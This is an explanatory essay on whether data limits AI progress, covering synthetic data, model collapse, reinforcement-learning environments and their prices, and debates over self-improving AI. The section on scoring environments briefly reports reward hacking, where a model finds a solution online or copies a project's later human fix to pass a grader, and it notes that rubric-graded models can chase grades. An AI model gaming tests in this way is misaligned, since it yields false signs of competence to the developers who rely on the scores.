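*Nemotron 3 Ultra* also describes synthetic data that Nvidia made to fix particular weaknesses and tested on other Nemotron models. In one case, Nvidia extracted facts from Wikipedia articles and had a 30-billion-parameter model turn each into a question. Adding these questions to the last 100 billion tokens of training raised a model's score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 40.2% to 50.2%. Legal data, much of it synthetic, raised the average LegalBench score from 64.6% to 74.7%. New questions modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks raised the GPQA score from 30.8% to 41.9%, while the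 average score in mathematics hardly changed.

These gains are large for so little added text, but the synthetic questions often resembled the tests. One of the legal datasets is named after LegalBench. The scores therefore don't show how much the model improved at legal work in general.

Other developers reuse Nvidia's text. About 70% of the pretraining text for *Motif 3* came from Nvidia's public datasets, which mix filtered web pages with synthetic text. A mistake one model makes when rewriting text can therefore spread to models from several companies.

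### Model collapse

Rare facts can disappear when each model trains on text written by the one before it. Suppose people have written 1,000 documents, and each of 100 rare facts appears in just one of them. A model learns this collection perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents by sampling from it at random. Each rare fact has a (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37% chance of appearing in none of them. If the next model trains only on the new documents, it cannot recover the missing facts.

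| Generations of models | Rare facts left if new text replaces old | Rare facts left if developers keep all text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 100 |
| 2 | 47 | 100 |
| 5 | 27 | 100 |
| 10 | 16 | 100 |

Chance alone removes most of the rare facts in this example, even though no model makes a mistake. The 16 that survive become about six times as common as before.

Shumailov and colleagues published the first prominent demonstration of model collapse in Nature in 2024. According to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that indiscriminate training on model-written text made rare events vanish and narrowed the models' behaviour, and that the damage was irreversible.

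In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that results showing model collapse depend on throwing away the human data. When they added each generation's synthetic data to all the earlier data, the error levelled off.

The simplest case is estimating an average. If each new sample replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of random error, so after ten generations the variance is ten times that of the original estimate. If the samples accumulate, the tenth is only a tenth of the total, and its random error adds only 1/10² as much variance. The total after many generations is:

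1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a wide range of statistical models. Accumulating data limits the damage from training on synthetic text, but it doesn't make that text as good as human text.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It presents a proof that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse can be worse in larger models. But its comparison keeps the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. It also counts a model as collapsed if it stays worse than one trained entirely on real data, even if its error doesn't keep growing across generations. *Position* (2025) traces much of the dispute to such differences in how papers define "model collapse" and what they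 assume.

Later work has looked at how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, collapse is inevitable when synthetic data replaces all the real data, but it also suggests that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) covers the more realistic case in which people keep producing new data. In that case, collapse doesn't occur as long as the new real data has enough weight in training, but too much synthetic data still makes the model worse.

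These proofs concern models far simpler than a chatbot. When Kang and colleagues trained language models on rephrased text, they saw no sign of collapse, but training on generated textbook chapters raised the loss much as the theory predicts. They tested only one generation, so they could have missed damage that builds up slowly over several.

DeepSeek removed mass-produced web text from the training data for *DeepSeek-V4* to reduce the risk of collapse. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, it also removed poor machine translations and text by weaker models. DeepSeek regards such text as hidden repetition that may do harm over a long training run. But it is preparing to use synthetic data on a large scale.

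### Why mathematics and code are different

Verified generation can teach a model to do things that neither it nor any teacher could do reliably. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem in 2% of attempts. If it tries each of 1,000 problems 100 times, it will solve about 87% of them at least once (1 − 0.98^100). Training the model on the solutions that pass the tests can make these rare successes much more common, because the tests add information about which solutions are right.

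This depends on an accurate test. In 100 attempts, the model produces two right answers and 98 wrong ones. If the test lets through 1% of the wrong answers, about a third of the answers that pass are wrong. If it lets through 10%, more than four in five are wrong.

A computer can run a program or compare a number with the known answer in seconds, and it can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A historical essay or a piece of legal advice has no such test, and an expert may need an hour to judge it. Even in code, tests can miss faults, as they did in the SWE-bench changes that human maintainers rejected.

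Where no exact test exists, developers can have a model grade answers against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains. *Autodata* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,300 synthetic tasks, with a larger model grading the answers this way. The trained model's score on a hard set of similar tasks rose from 0.37 to 0.63. The test tasks came from the same process as the training tasks, so the gain is weak evidence that the model would give better answers to questions people ask. A model can also learn to get higher grades without giving better answers.

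Much synthetic data goes unchecked, and a lot of it comes from distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another, called the teacher. SK Telecom, a Korean company, used stronger open models to write some of the pretraining data for its own model, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes training agents to use a computer's command line, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher because it did well on such tasks. In one experiment, the researchers kept only the attempts that passed tests, but only some of the tasks had tests.

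The *K2-Horizon* team did not check the output of many of its data-generation processes. It relied instead on real source material, including 1.3 million office documents and PDFs that it turned into tasks. The team argues that the data isn't necessarily limited by what the teacher model can do. That is plausible when a task contains information from a real document, but the teacher's mistakes can still get into the unchecked answers.

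### How far synthetic text stretches the supply

The experiments with scarce text give a rough idea of how long synthetic data could delay the exhaustion of human text. If training sets grow 2.5-fold a year, making human text go 1.8 times as far would delay exhaustion by about eight months. Yu and Xiong's best case, 8.6 times for a 400-million-parameter model, would delay it by about 28 months. If training sets grow only 1.5-fold a year, the delays would be about 17 months and just over five years.

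The largest current training sets contain thousands of times more text than any of those experiments used. When each model had a tenth of the amount of human text given by the Chinchilla ratio, Yu and Xiong's gain shrank from 5.2 times for the smallest model to 3.4 times for the largest, so the lower estimates are safer for a frontier model. The number of synthetic tokens is a poor guide to how much new information they contain. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens that DatologyAI produced by rephrasing web pages, but these can't contain as many new facts as the same amount of new human writing.

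The case for synthetic text is stronger in languages with little writing online. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia translated English documents into 12 Indian languages and discarded translations that failed a quality check. In its tests, making Indian languages 10% of the training mixture helped substantially, and raising the share further brought smaller gains. Translation can provide Tamil text about chemistry or computing, but it can't supply local knowledge that people have written down only in Tamil, or not at all.

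People still have to supply the source material. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model that was trained entirely on synthetic text and did much better at answering questions than the same model trained on web pages. But the synthetic text was based on 50,000 human-written Wikipedia articles. A model can rewrite those articles in many ways, but it can't learn from them about a law passed after they were written.

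People also write many of the problems and tests, and check samples of the output. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that models trained only on synthetic data often do worse than models trained on a mixture that includes some human text. It also argues that improving data will become harder once models surpass the best human experts, because developers will have no better human work to copy. They could still make progress where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

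## Is data what now limits AI progress?

A developer that runs short of human text can still improve its models with more compute, better algorithms or another kind of data, so a shortage of text doesn't prove that data limits AI progress. Data is the main limit only if 10% more data would speed up progress more than 10% more compute or 10% more researchers would.

What AI companies spend on data and compute gives indirect evidence of how much each one helps. Suppose a company spends $19 on compute for every $1 on data, so that 10% more compute costs 19 times as much as 10% more data. If the company has balanced its budget well, the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit, so 10% more compute must help about 19 times as much as 10% more data. But this reasoning holds only if the company can buy more data of the same quality at about the same price. If it can't, data may be what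 limits progress even though the company spends little on it.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay on data and self-improving AI in September 2026, divides data shortages into three kinds and credits the division to Herbie Bradley:

- A shortage of quantity means too little of the kind of data a developer already has, such as encyclopedia articles or programming tasks of a given difficulty.
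- A shortage of quality means that the data covers the right skills but doesn't demonstrate them well enough. Expert solutions to hard mathematics problems, written out step by step, would help.
- A shortage of coverage means that some knowledge or skill is missing altogether, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

Forecasts of when text will run out are about quantity. A developer can have trillions of unused tokens and still lack some kinds of data it needs. For example, it may have many finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

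Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that people in most jobs write about their work without recording the work itself. His example is Dominion, a game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write persuasively about the game but isn't a great player, because a model trained on advice learns to produce text that looks like good advice. Programming is the main exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to program.

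Rewriting or repeating text can't do much about missing coverage, because the source material was never written down. Someone has to produce it.

### What AI companies buy

The most direct way to buy data is to pay experts for demonstrations, which a model learns to imitate. Davidson cites reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. Companies could also record workers' screens during their ordinary jobs, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* warns that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

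AI companies also buy reinforcement learning environments, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Writing for Epoch AI in January 2026, Barber and Denain described this market after hearing from 18 people at environment sellers and AI developers. The sellers benefit when good environments sound scarce and valuable, so their statements are more credible when buyers confirm them.

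Demonstrations are useful for tasks that someone can do well but nobody can grade automatically. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable grader and attempts that differ in quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer demonstrations because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run and demonstrations are easy to add to an existing training mix.

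There is good evidence that this later training can drive progress for a while without more pretraining. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's main models came from what it did after pretraining. In that case, a shortage of web text can't have been what limited those gains, though a shortage of good tasks could have been.

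### Building and scoring an environment

A coding environment contains a program with a known fault, tools for editing and running it, and a grader that tests the result. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of such tasks, gets them from GitHub, where programmers publish code and propose changes to it. An automated process does the following:

1. It collects about 450,000 proposed changes from 30,000 projects.
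2. It keeps changes that solved a clearly described problem, that the project accepted and that added or altered tests.
3. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing the program.
4. The process runs the tests before and after the human fix. At least one test must fail beforehand, every failing test must pass afterwards, and no test that passed before may fail.

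Only 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5%. Another method, SWE-smith, uses a language model to add bugs to working code and keeps those that make at least one test fail, so a single project can supply many tasks.

Office work has no public archive like GitHub, so companies have to build more of their environments by hand. An environment might be a copy of a holiday-rental website, with the task of finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. The grader compares the model's answer with the right one. One copied website can support hundreds of tasks, but a researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that many copies are too buggy to be useful.

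During training, the model attempts each task many times, and the training algorithm compares the scores. If 16 of 64 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the algorithm makes the successful approaches more likely. If all 64 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task.

The task therefore has to suit the model's ability. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has only a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. At a success rate of 2%, the chance is 73%. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one said a developer might drop a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Unlike web pages, tasks stop being useful as models improve, so developers need a continuing supply of harder ones.

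The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. It might find the solution online, or look through the project's later history and copy the human fix. Builders usually need many rounds of checking to close such loopholes. Even a secure grader can measure too little, since several programs may pass the same tests when only one has a design that other programmers would want to maintain.

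### What the data costs

Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the supplier sell the same material to competitors. A researcher at a newer AI company confirmed the range for a single task, which makes it more credible than if only a seller had given it.

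Training on a task can cost more than the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the compute as follows:

500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480

If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. By this estimate, a developer that saves a few hundred dollars by buying a poor task may waste much more on compute. But Mechanize sells environments, and its assumptions make expensive ones look like better value. The figure of 500,000 tokens is extrapolated by about a year, and a developer that runs its own model may pay much less than $15 per million tokens. At a third of that price, the compute would cost $800, less than a $2,000 task.

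Total spending on data is large but far below spending on compute. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a news report that Barber and Denain cite. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion. These are different companies, and the first figure leaves out other purchased data. Will Depue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that outside suppliers receive about $7 billion a year in total. Developers also use compute to generate data. Transformer mentions guesses that this takes around 20% of all compute, which would make data a much larger part of the budget than payments to suppliers alone.

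According to the budget argument, AI companies still expect more from extra compute than from extra data. However, one founder told Barber and Denain that his company could earn more if it could produce more tasks of the required quality. If many suppliers are in that position, developers want more good data than they can buy, so their low spending on data doesn't show that they place little value on it.

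It isn't clear how far a shortage of experts causes this. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. A researcher on the buying side agreed that managing them is hard, partly because contractors may secretly have a language model do their work. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs sells environments, told Transformer that the supply of top specialists in attacking AI systems is limited. The founder and McIntyre can both be right, since there are far more accountants than people who are unusually good at tricking AI agents.

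Supply is also growing. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. They think Anthropic buys from many of them so that competition lowers prices. Competition should help with routine tasks, but it won't quickly produce more people with rare skills.

### Robots and recorded experience

Robotics is limited more by what its data records than by how much data exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, puts the world's video data at 10^15 to 10^16 tokens, at least ten times the roughly 100 trillion tokens of usable public text. But a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't record how hard their fingers pressed or what commands a robot's motors would need to do the same. Someone has to collect that information with sensors or by operating robots.

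By early 2026, models that turn images and spoken instructions into movements could follow a command such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled setting. The review found that they still did poorly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events. Depue thinks physical work is about three years behind software, though he doesn't explain how he got that figure.

Real-world practice is also slow. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, and it could lose games without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars have taken decades to develop. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that attributes this to safety and practical limits on how quickly each round of learning can happen.

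Robots can practice faster in a simulator, but its builders have to know how the real world behaves in the situations that matter. If nobody has recorded how a wet cardboard box gives way in a robot's grip, the simulated box may behave unrealistically, and the robot will learn the wrong way to hold it.

So the main limit on progress can differ between fields. More compute helps a lot in mathematics, where a computer can check answers and a developer can easily produce new problems. A developer training a kitchen robot would probably gain less from ten times the compute than from ten times as many varied recordings.

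### The case for spending $100 billion

Depue argues that data coverage is already the main limit on AI in most of the economy. In his view, AI companies have the training methods to automate most office work, and current models would be as good at accounting as at programming if the data covered both equally well. He expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, for which it would have to nearly double every year from $7 billion in 2026.

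He also expects data to become more valuable as models improve. If a job has 50 steps and a model must get all of them right, a model that is 98% accurate per step completes the job 36% of the time, and one that is 99% accurate completes it 61% of the time. A dataset that adds that percentage point would add little to a chatbot but would be worth a great deal to a company that wants to automate the job.

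Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, predicts that AI companies will have to spend over $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. His forecast is smaller than Depue's, which is for a single year. Ho thinks language models transfer skills poorly from one kind of work to another, so developers must collect data for each kind. He adds that most work depends heavily on its context and is hard to grade. A developer who watches an expert succeed can't tell whether a different approach would have failed.

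Ho now has a company that sells such data, so he would profit if AI companies believed him. He does point out that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only about 30% of the time on complex analyses in bioinformatics, one of the areas his first products cover. The low score fits his explanation, but more compute or better reasoning could also improve the model's performance on these tasks without any bioinformatics data.

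*Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes a more general version of the argument. It concludes that if compute grows while the data and the means of checking answers stay fixed, the gains eventually reach a ceiling set by the supply of verifiable information about the real world.

### Why others point to compute

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the speed of recent progress to resources that existed before ChatGPT, including a large chip industry and vast amounts of digital text. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars that a leading model requires, and the essay judges that three of them have had little success. Money for compute therefore isn't enough by itself, though the essay attributes Meta's failure to poor management and leadership changes,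 not a lack of data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that the compute for the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching a hard limit in energy, chips or data. Text alone might fall slightly short. Under the square-root rule, a run with 125 times as much compute needs about 11 times as much text. Starting from 30 trillion tokens, that is about 335 trillion, slightly more than the estimated public stock of 300 trillion. Developers could avoid the limit by training larger models or by using images, video or synthetic data.

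According to the same review, experts disagree about whether a shortage of good data will force developers to change their methods, especially after 2030. In one of the review's four scenarios for 2030, progress slows for several reasons, including data supply. In another, progress continues at its recent speed, with no substantial limit on data or compute.

AI100, a Stanford project that convenes experts every five years, gave a more pessimistic assessment in November 2026. Its panel found that scaling is reaching limits on both data and compute, and that the frontier is moving towards models that reason for longer before answering, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026). *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel sees a shortage of new high-quality data and considers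 compute for frontier models too expensive. The panel expects the next advances to rely on better algorithms and smaller models.

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because a resource can become too expensive well before it reaches a hard limit. But neither compares the benefit of 10% more data with that of 10% more compute, so neither shows whether data or compute is the main limit on progress. The AI100 panel also expects the next five years to bring as many surprises as the last five if the current pace continues.

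### How much algorithmic progress is really better data?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and everything else, which they call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that most of this algorithmic progress is better data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but is far more capable. He thinks the main reason is that Qwen3's training data was much closer to the tasks people test and care about.

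The comparison doesn't isolate quality, because Qwen3 also had more data. Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence and suggests an experiment that would provide it. Researchers would train a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each on 2022 data and again on 2025 data, using the same amount of compute for all four models. If the newer data improved the models much more than the newer design did, he would be right.

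Whether data limits AI progress makes a large difference to forecasts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, with a plausible range of two to six. If two thirds of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from better data, then data would contribute a factor of 2.1 a year and algorithms a factor of 1.4. In that case, if data stopped improving, efficiency would rise only threefold over three years instead of 27-fold.

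Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report presents this as a promising sign for approaches that rely on data quality and later stages of training. The result fits Millidge's view, but the two models differ in too many ways to credit the data alone.

Millidge sees companies' heavy spending on experts and environments as a bad sign. He argues that a system that needs people to prepare examples of every skill still lacks a true general intelligence's ability to learn. He also saw signs in 2025 that real improvements in algorithms were starting to contribute more to progress.

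### Would a data shortage stop AI from improving itself?

If AI takes over AI research, it might find ways to do without more data. Davidson imagines three phases. First, companies scale up their models until AI contributes as much to the research as their human staff. In the second phase, which he calls a software intelligence explosion, AI rapidly improves its own software inside a data centre. Finally, it learns the details of thousands of jobs and spreads through the economy.

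He thinks data could significantly delay the first phase. There is plenty of code to learn from, but little data that demonstrates research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Ho considers this the main obstacle. In an interview with Roytburg (2026), *‘I’m just stuck’*, he said models were bad at proposing experiments and at recognising which results mattered. But METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research, so models can evidently speed up the work before they can do all of it.

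Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem in the second phase, because progress in software means getting the same abilities from less compute and data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. He does expect progress to slow for two other reasons. Once models surpass the experts, they will have no better human work to copy. And when AI invents a new method, it won't have millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs to learn it from, as it did for the old ones. AI can write such material itself, but that takes compute.

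Davidson argues that these problems would lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. A made-up example shows how much depends on that assumption:

| Effect of the data shortage | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| The delay factor grows by 50% at each step | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

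In the second row, progress is slower but speeds up just as before. In the third, the shortage gets worse as AI advances and cancels the acceleration. Davidson would be surprised if the real slowdown more than doubled the length of the explosion, because he thinks AI would face the same lack of human examples at each new stage. That is plausible, but nobody can measure it yet, and new methods might become harder to explain and test as they get further from what people understand.

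His forecast also starts from past improvements in efficiency. He accepts that much of the improvement may have come from better data that people supplied, as Millidge argues, in which case earlier forecasts of an explosion, including his own, were too aggressive.

### Can AI learn a job without doing it?

Davidson calculates that collecting data for the third phase needn't take long. If 1,000 people in a job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. A learning method as efficient as a person's should need far less than that.

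Companies may refuse to share the knowledge that gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson replies that an AI company could pay these companies more than their expected future profits, or train a separate model that only they can use. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

Reed doubts that recordings would be enough. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, AI would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and developers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks these delays could add several years.

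He also argues that some of the necessary data doesn't exist anywhere. Nobody knows how customers will respond to a new product until someone offers it to them, so no simulation can supply the answer, and even a method that needs 1,000 times fewer examples would have none to learn from.

Davidson and Reed agree that a trained model transfers poorly from one job to another. They disagree about whether AI can use mostly digital and simulated tasks to develop a general learning method and confirm that it works. Davidson thinks it can, because earlier learning methods have transferred well. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, and the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was invented for text but also works for images and sound. Reed replies that AI researchers confined to a data centre would have only their own tests to judge a method by, so they could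 end up with one that does well on those tests and poorly everywhere else.

The time it takes to see results matters as much as the number of examples. Suppose learning to launch products takes 1,000 attempts with current methods, and each attempt takes three months to succeed or fail. A method 100 times as efficient needs only ten. If AI can make all ten attempts at once, it learns in three months, but if each attempt has to build on the one before, it needs two and a half years. Davidson's estimate of 300 years of experience in four months applies to work that many people can do at the same time.

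### The evidence on sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example. People show that much better sample efficiency is possible. Transformer notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. The comparison overstates the gap, because the teenager has already spent about 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do.

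The gap is also large for language. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, or about 275 million tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 120,000 times as many. But the model stores far more facts than any person knows, and people learn from much besides words, so this ratio is only a rough guide to the difference in efficiency.

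Davidson says it is uncertain how much the sample efficiency of training language models has risen, and he isn't sure that the efficiency of training from scratch will ever match that of people. Reed thinks most of the gains in efficiency came from better data. Neither cites a direct measurement of the trend.

The experiments with scarce text give only a partial answer. Kim and colleagues estimated that unlimited compute would reduce the data needed by a factor of five. That would shrink a gap of 120,000 times to 24,000 times, but the estimate came from small models, so a frontier developer might not get the same gain.

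Davidson sees better prospects in other approaches. A model can already learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters, and this takes far less data than training. He expects AI researchers to extend this ability so that a model can keep learning throughout a job. They could also turn a small amount of real data into a larger set of synthetic examples.

AlphaZero is weaker evidence than it first appears. It shows that one learning method can master several games, but it learned each one by playing an enormous number of games against itself, with exact rules and a clear result in each. A method that works across several tasks can still need far more practice than a hospital or factory could provide.

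Davidson suggests developing a method on programming and mathematics, then testing whether it quickly learns very different digital tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft, using specialised accounting software or navigating an awkward government computer system. AI companies could start such tests now. If the method needed only a few examples of each task, Reed's position would be much harder to defend for office work, though robots would still need to be tested in a real kitchen.
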